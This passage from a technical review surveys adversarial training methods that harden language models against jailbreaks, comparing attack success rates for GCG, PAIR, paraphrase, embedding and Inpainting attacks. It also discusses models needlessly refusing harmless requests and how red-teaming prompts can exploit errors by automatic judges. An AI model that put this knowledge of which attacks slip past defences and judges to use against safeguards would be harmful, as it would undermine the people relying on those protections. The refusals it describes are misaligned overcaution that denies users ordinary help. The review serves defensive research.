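where C₅₀(A,B) is the computation that test attack B needs to reach 50% success. For the two versions of Qwen3-4B, JailBroken is the cheapest attack both times, so W rises from 21.2 to 24.5. The larger improvement under PAIR doesn't affect it, and neither does the loss under GCG, which is still far more expensive. Taking the minimum also protects against gradient masking, provided that the list includes attacks that don't use gradients. A model that merely confuses GCG would still be cheap to break with a template.

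The absolute compute figures need careful interpretation. The formula of Ehghaghi and colleagues counts the compute used by the model that judges whether each answer is harmful. With the model sizes and text lengths they give, one judgement takes about 30 trillion FLOPs, compared with about two trillion for Qwen3-4B's answer. An attacker who reads the answer instead would avoid most of that compute. A single judgement would exceed the 21.2 trillion FLOPs they report for JailBroken, so the published totals don't seem to follow directly from the formula.

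"Not reached" means only that ten steps were too few, and Howe and colleagues ran GCG for up to 128 steps. Attackers can also save compute by preparing an attack on a smaller model. Ehghaghi and colleagues optimised GCG strings on a half-billion-parameter model, and the strings succeeded on 15% of requests to an eight-billion-parameter model. A score for a training attack should include strings prepared on other models, or it will overstate how much compute an attacker needs.

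## Training attacks for large language models

An attack on an image can change each colour value slightly, but an attack on text can't make such small changes because a prompt either contains a word or doesn't. The goal of adversarial training also differs, as Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) point out in *HarmBench*, which introduces a standard set of tests for harmful behaviour. Training an image classifier aims to keep its answer the same when the input changes slightly, whereas training a chat model aims to restrict what it will write, whatever the prompt. Researchers score the result by attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that an attack gets the model to answer.

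### Training on text

A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ different strings of 20 tokens, so no program can try them all. GCG, the gradient-guided search described in the previous section, examines only a tiny fraction of them, but it still took Mazeika and colleagues about 20 minutes per example on a model with seven billion parameters. At that rate, attacking 10,000 prompts once would take 139 days on one GPU.

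Their training method, Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2), saves time by reusing earlier attacks. It keeps a pool of 180 attack prompts. At each training step, the program takes eight of them, improves each with five steps of GCG against the current model, and trains on the results. Every 50 steps it resets a fifth of the pool to keep the prompts varied. The loss is

$$L=-\log\big(1-p(t\mid x)\big)-\log p(r\mid x)+L_{\text{chat}}$$

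Here x is an attack prompt, t is the harmful answer the attack is meant to produce, and r is a fixed refusal. The first two terms make t less likely and r more likely. L_chat is the ordinary training loss on harmless conversations, which helps keep the model from refusing everything.

Training took 16 hours on eight GPUs. GCG then succeeded on 5.9% of requests, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat, an open model with conventional safety training. The improvement was smaller against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR, which rewrites requests. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that robustness to many attacks may require training on several different ones.

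### Training on the model's internal vectors

A language model turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that a program can change slightly. The attack in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) adds a small vector δ to every embedding in a harmful request and follows the gradient for ten steps, much as PGD does with images. The size of δ is limited to 5% to 10% of the average embedding's size. The attack takes 20 forward and backward passes per example, compared with 2,570 for R2D2's five steps of GCG.

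Their first training method, CAT, uses nearly the same loss as R2D2:

$$L=\log p(t\mid x+\delta)-\log p(r\mid x+\delta)+L_{\text{chat}}$$

The first term keeps falling as the harmful answer becomes less likely, so CAT sets cut-offs beyond which the first two terms have almost no effect. A second method, CAPO, needs no harmless conversations because it compares the model with its original version, p₀:

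$$L=\Big(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2,\qquad h=\log\frac{p(r\mid x+\delta)}{p_0(r\mid x)}-\log\frac{p(t\mid x+\delta)}{p_0(t\mid x)}$$

The quantity h measures how much more the attacked model favours the refusal than the original model did without an attack. CAPO pulls h towards a fixed target, so training does not push the model further from its original behaviour once h reaches that target.

Both methods made models more robust to text attacks. PAIR succeeded on 10% of requests to a CAT-trained version of Zephyr 7B, an open chat model, and on 40% of requests to the R2D2 version. Phi-3-Mini, a small model, resisted GCG, PAIR and a third text attack, AutoDAN, on all 40 test requests after training with CAPO.

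An ablation gives the clearest evidence that the attack itself is useful. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained another model, Gemma, with CAPO but without the perturbations, it became no more robust. Perturbing the embeddings in one step worked about as well as using ten steps, but damaged the model's other abilities slightly more.

They also suggest using embedding attacks to estimate robustness to text attacks more quickly. Across several versions of Gemma trained with CAPO, the losses under the embedding attack and GCG had a correlation of 0.99 (p = 0.0075). These figures imply a sample of only four models, and all of them were trained in the same way. The correlation might be much weaker across models trained on different attacks, and researchers would need it to hold for those models.

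### Combining text and embedding attacks

Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025), in *MixAT*, applied both kinds of attack to the same example. For half of the training batches, their program first replaces the harmful request with a persuasive paraphrase from PAP, an existing text attack. It then perturbs the paraphrase's embeddings. For the other half, it perturbs the original request. If R(x) is the set of paraphrases, the attack searches

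$$\{x'+\delta:\;x'\in R(x),\;\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon\}$$

The loss has the same three parts as before. A variant called DualAT also trains on paraphrases and perturbed embeddings, but never applies both to the same example.

Dékány and colleagues tested versions of Zephyr 7B with seven attacks on 40 harmful requests. The table shows success rates for four of the attacks and the share of requests on which at least one of the seven succeeded. The last column gives the share of harmless requests that the model answered in XSTest, a test for needless refusals.

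| Training attack | PAP | PAIR | GCG | Human jailbreaks | At least one attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 97.5% | 85.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 98.8% |
| GCG (R2D2) | 65.0% | 7.5% | 0.0% | 45.0% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| Paraphrases | 2.5% | 15.0% | 55.0% | 57.5% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| Embeddings (CAT) | 25.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% | 0.0% | 67.5% | 50.0% |
| Either (DualAT) | 2.5% | 15.0% | 10.0% | 2.5% | 22.5% | 47.2% |
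| Both at once (MixAT) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 12.5% | 5.0% | 15.0% | 74.0% |
| MixAT with some GCG | 0.0% | 5.0% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 56.4% |

Training on text attacks or embedding attacks alone leaves at least two thirds of requests open to at least one attack, while training on both leaves less than a quarter open. Shorter training does not explain this gain, because CAT on a schedule comparable to MixAT's still left 75.0% of requests open. Applying both attacks to the same example also seems to help. Across nine mixing ratios, the share of requests open to at least one attack averaged 13.9% for MixAT and 37.8% for DualAT, and MixAT did better at eight of the ratios.

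Attacks need to be updated as the model changes during training. When Dékány and colleagues instead generated them all in advance, using the model before adversarial training, MixAT's at-least-one attack success rate rose from 12.5% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 52.5% on Llama 3 8B.

The estimated training cost is $192 for R2D2, $20 for CAT and $11 for MixAT. MixAT is cheaper than CAT because it trains for 300 steps instead of 760. Adding GCG to a tenth of the examples raises MixAT's cost almost eightfold. Xhonneux and colleagues had calculated that R2D2 needs at least 299 times as much computation as their methods, but they assumed 2,000 training steps for R2D2, and the HarmBench paper gives 500. R2D2 takes 128 GPU-hours and CAT takes 13, a roughly tenfold difference.

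### Does a training attack need to be realistic?

Realism is a poor reason to choose or reject a training attack. Nobody can type a perturbed embedding, because the altered numbers generally match no token, yet training on such perturbations protects against prompts that people can type. The paraphrases in the table are far more realistic, but training on them alone left the model open to GCG and to jailbreaks written by people.

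A plausible explanation is that text attacks succeed by shifting the model's internal values, which an embedding attack can shift directly. The experiments don't test this explanation, and it can't be complete, since CAT left the model weak against rewritten requests.

Realism matters much more for test attacks than for training attacks. Test attacks are meant to predict what will happen when people attack the model, and a prompt that nobody could send is weak evidence about that. Researchers can reasonably train on inputs that nobody could send, as long as they test on realistic ones.

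### Success by at least one attack

Dékány and colleagues call the worst-case column in their table the "at least one attack" success rate, or ALO-ASR. Let S_ib be 1 if attack b gets a harmful answer to request i, and 0 otherwise. With N requests,

$$\text{ALO}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_b S_{ib}$$

This is the share of requests on which at least one attack on the list succeeds. Like union accuracy for images, it depends on whether the attacks succeed on the same requests, which the average success rate doesn't measure. It lies between the highest single success rate and the sum of all the rates.

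In an invented example, three attacks try ten requests on two models:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack 1 succeeds on | requests 1, 2, 3 | requests 1, 2 |
| Attack 2 succeeds on | requests 1, 2, 3 | requests 3, 4 |
| Attack 3 succeeds on | requests 1, 2, 3 | requests 5, 6 |
| Average success | 30% | 20% |
| At least one attack | 30% | 60% |

Model B looks safer on average, but an attacker who can try all three methods gets twice as many harmful answers from it.

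The two measures gave opposite rankings in the Zephyr results. Averaged over the seven attacks, success was 17.1% against CAT and 18.6% against latent adversarial training (LAT), which perturbs values deeper inside the model. But the at-least-one rate was higher against CAT, at 67.5% compared with 52.5% for LAT. This LAT model was still not a better choice, because training had left it unfit for ordinary use, answering only 45% of a set of simple harmless requests.

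Each of the 40 requests counts for 2.5 percentage points, and the attacks involve chance. Dékány and colleagues ran PAIR three times against the same CAT-trained model and got success rates of 42.5%, 17.5% and 5.0%. The model's at-least-one rate ranged from 40% to 70%. This variation may explain why two papers disagree about whether R2D2 or CAT is more robust to PAIR. Xhonneux and colleagues found a success rate of 40% against R2D2 and 10% against CAT, while the main results in *MixAT* show 7.5% against R2D2 and 42.5% against the released CAT model. The MixAT-trained model's at-least-one rate varied less, from 12.5% to 17.5%, so its lead over CAT is larger than this noise.

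### Short suffixes against long ones

Using shorter attacks is another way to reduce the time and memory needed for training on text. GCG adds a string, called a suffix, to a request, and longer suffixes take more time and memory to find. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, asked how long the training suffixes must be to protect against longer ones.

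They analysed a one-layer linear transformer, a much simplified language model, which learns a regression task from examples in its prompt. The attacker adds M altered examples to the prompt. Fu and colleagues proved an upper bound on the error whose attack-dependent term grows with

$$\frac{\sqrt{M_{\text{test}}}}{M_{\text{train}}}$$

If an attacker makes the suffix four times as long, the defender needs to double the training length to keep this ratio the same. The result doesn't give the training length needed for a particular level of safety, because the bound has unknown constants.

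Fu and colleagues then trained five chat models on GCG suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens and tested them with suffixes of up to 120. GCG's success rate rose with the ratio on every model, with correlations above 0.7. This supports the practical advice more than the exact formula, since the success rate would probably also correlate with similar ratios such as M_test/M_train. Training with 20 tokens cut the success rate by at least 30% in all experiments with suffix attacks. On Vicuna 7B, this training took 13.8 hours, compared with 20.4 hours for 50 tokens.

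Training with longer suffixes gave no extra protection against PAIR, which adds no suffix. PAIR's success rate on Vicuna fell from 84% without adversarial training to 42% after training with 20-token suffixes, but was 55% after training with 50-token suffixes. On Llama 3 8B, the ratio also didn't predict the success of the four other suffix attacks. Fu and colleagues point out that training had already reduced the success of two of these attacks almost to zero on most models, which leaves little variation to predict. The PAIR results are harder to explain this way, and suggest that strengthening a training attack mainly helps against attacks of the same kind.

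### Covering more ways of asking

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, argue that researchers have focused too much on searching for attacks near each training prompt. A model may resist elaborate attacks on the prompts it has seen but fail when someone makes the same request in the past tense or another language. Their method, Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), uses a text-generating model to produce many natural prompts that could lead to a given harmful answer. It keeps the 16 most effective prompts for each kind of harm and applies an embedding attack to them during training.

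The expected loss on generated prompts provably differs from that on real prompts by at most 2Mτ, where M is the largest possible loss and τ measures how far the generated prompts are from the real distribution. This bound explains why better generated prompts should help, but it gives no guarantee for an actual model unless someone knows τ.

The table gives attack success rates for Llama 3 8B on 100 harmful requests. BoN tries many random variations of a prompt, and Inpainting generates prompts with the method DAT uses for its training prompts.

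| Training | GCG | PAIR | BoN | Inpainting | At least one attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| LAT | 9% | 15% | 0% | 94% | 94% |
| MixAT with GCG | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% |
| Generated prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% |

DAT's worst-case rate is less than half of any other method's, but this advantage comes entirely from Inpainting. The last column also includes direct requests, which succeeded 2% of the time against DAT and 1% against MixAT. Without Inpainting, DAT's worst-case rate would be between 8% and 18% and MixAT's between 4% and 10%, so MixAT would probably do best. The comparison therefore favours DAT in the same way that testing a model with the attack used to train it does.

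Still, Inpainting prompts are fluent text that also works on other models, and they broke every earlier defence at least 77% of the time, which is a serious weakness regardless of who found it. The result also shows how much a worst-case rate depends on which attacks are tested. The same kind of MixAT model had a worst-case rate of 15% in Dékány and colleagues' tests, which used seven attacks but not Inpainting.

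When Hu and colleagues increased the number of generated prompts from one to 16 per kind of harm, robustness to Inpainting rose from 46% to 78%. But when they used the 16 least effective prompts instead of the 16 most effective, and compared models that were equally willing to answer harmless requests, robustness was only 39%, lower than with a single effective prompt. As with the malware detectors, variety helped only when the examples were effective attacks.

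### Changing the weights instead of the attack

Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, kept the attacks from CAT, CAPO and MixAT and changed only how the training loss combines the examples. Ordinary training averages their losses. The new method, WARDEN, gives an example with loss ℓ a weight proportional to

$$e^{\ell/(\lambda+\kappa)}$$

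The constant κ keeps the calculation stable, and λ controls how strongly training concentrates on the worst cases. The weights for losses of 1, 2 and 3 are 9%, 24% and 67% if λ + κ = 1, but 30%, 33% and 37% if λ + κ = 10.

On Mistral 7B, recalculating λ at every step reduced CAPO's average attack success from 44.1% to 20.6%, while keeping λ fixed at 5 raised it to 53.6%. All three cases used the same attack method, so a researcher who attributed final robustness to the attack could be wrong by 33 percentage points.

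Zhang and colleagues used 40 requests and four kinds of test: direct requests, human jailbreaks, AutoDAN and GCG. They didn't include PAIR or PAP, which CAT had done poorly against, and they didn't report an at-least-one rate. Their results therefore can't show whether reweighting fixes the weaknesses that MixAT and DAT were designed to address.

### Fine-tuning on generated red-team prompts

Red teaming means looking for prompts that make a model misbehave. Researchers who automate it often count how many such prompts their program finds. A more direct test of the prompts' value is to fine-tune the model on them and see whether it becomes safer.

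Wichers, Denison and Beirami (2024) did this in *Gradient-Based Language Model Red Teaming* with GBRT, a method that uses gradients from a safety classifier to find prompts that lead to unsafe responses. In one version, the classifier receives only the response, so a toxic prompt can't distort its score. They fine-tuned a two-billion-parameter model on 224 of the prompts they found, then ran both versions again. Elsewhere in the paper, they attacked a model they had made safer with data from human raters. The table shows the share of prompts that were unique and got an unsafe response.

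| Test attack | Original model | Fine-tuned on GBRT prompts | Fine-tuned on human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GBRT | 33% | 2% | 18% |
| GBRT, response only | 42% | 11% | 0% |

Wichers and colleagues concluded that training on GBRT prompts makes the model more robust to red teaming. They showed this only for the methods that supplied the training prompts, although their paper also includes human-written prompts and a rival red-teaming program they could have used. Conventional safety training also did better against one of the two attacks (last column), which is another reason to doubt their conclusion. They also didn't check whether the fine-tuned model still answered harmless questions.

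In *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming and Safety Tuning*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained a prompt generator as a GFlowNet, a model that is trained to produce outputs in proportion to their reward. It is trained to generate a prompt with a reward of 3 three times as often as one with a reward of 1, whereas a program that only maximises reward would settle on the first. Models fine-tuned on the resulting prompts resisted attacks from other red-teaming methods. This is a harder test than the one used for GBRT, so it gives stronger evidence of the prompts' value. Lee and colleagues take this result as a reason to look for diverse prompts, since a defence has to cover many kinds of attack.

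### Needless refusals

A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero, so a low rate means little unless the model still answers harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues found that the R2D2 model often refused harmless requests. For example, it refused "Tell me a story" but answered the same request phrased as a polite question. Phrasing had the same effect on harmful requests, so the model had partly learned to refuse a style of sentence instead of harmful content.

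The original evaluation missed this problem. Mazeika and colleagues reported a score of 6.0 out of 10 on a conversation test, close to the 6.5 of a comparable model. Multiple-choice knowledge tests can also miss the problem, because researchers usually run them without the formatting that marks a user's message in a chat. Zephyr trained with R2D2 scored 56.1% on MMLU, a common knowledge test, and undefended Zephyr scored 56.2%. However, the R2D2 model answered 33.6% of the harmless requests in XSTest, while the undefended model answered 98.8%.

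Newer methods still have this problem. MixAT lowered the share of XSTest requests that Llama 3 8B answered from 98.0% to 40.0%. On Zephyr, three training runs that differed only in their random seed produced models that answered 62.8%, 74.0% and 88.4% of the requests, though the at-least-one rate was 12.5% each time. Adding WARDEN to CAPO lowered average attack success on Zephyr from 22.6% to 12.1%, but it also lowered the share of simple harmless requests the model answered from 97.5% to 47.5%. On Mistral, robustness improved more, and that share fell by only 2.5 points.

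Comparing models that refuse equally often would make the scores fairer. Hu and colleagues did this by training models with different settings and plotting robustness against the share of XSTest requests answered. Dékány and colleagues adjust a model without retraining it by multiplying the weight changes from adversarial training by a factor between 0 and 1.5. A larger factor makes the model more robust but less useful, so researchers could tune each model's factor until all the models answer the same share of harmless requests.

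### Errors by the automatic judge

Another language model usually classifies answers as harmful or harmless. Mazeika and colleagues compared several automatic methods with human labels on about 600 responses. Their own classifier agreed with people 93.2% of the time, while a simple check for refusal phrases agreed 69.9% of the time. With the phrase check, changing how many tokens the model generated could also shift the measured success rate by up to 30%.

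An error rate of 7% is large compared with attack success rates against the best defences. Errors also add up in a worst-case score. If a judge wrongly calls 2% of safe answers harmful, and its errors are independent, a perfectly safe model tested with seven attacks would have an at-least-one rate of about 13%.

The problem is worse when the attack uses the judge to find its prompts, because it can find prompts whose responses the judge wrongly labels unsafe. The classifier that GBRT used during its search rated 71% of its prompts as successful, but a larger, independent classifier rated 33% as successful. Some of the supposedly unsafe responses were meaningless fragments of code. Another version of GBRT produced mostly German text, which the classifier judged less reliably, and its success rate fell from 24% to 19% when Wichers and colleagues translated the responses into English. Training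 a model on such prompts would partly teach it to avoid responses that the classifier mislabels.

Mazeika and colleagues provide a separate classifier for developing attacks and reserve the main one for final tests. This helps only if the two make different mistakes. The development classifier misjudged 51 of the labelled responses and the main one misjudged 41, including 26 that both got wrong. If their errors were independent, they would have shared only three or four, so an attack that fools the development classifier has a good chance of fooling the main one.
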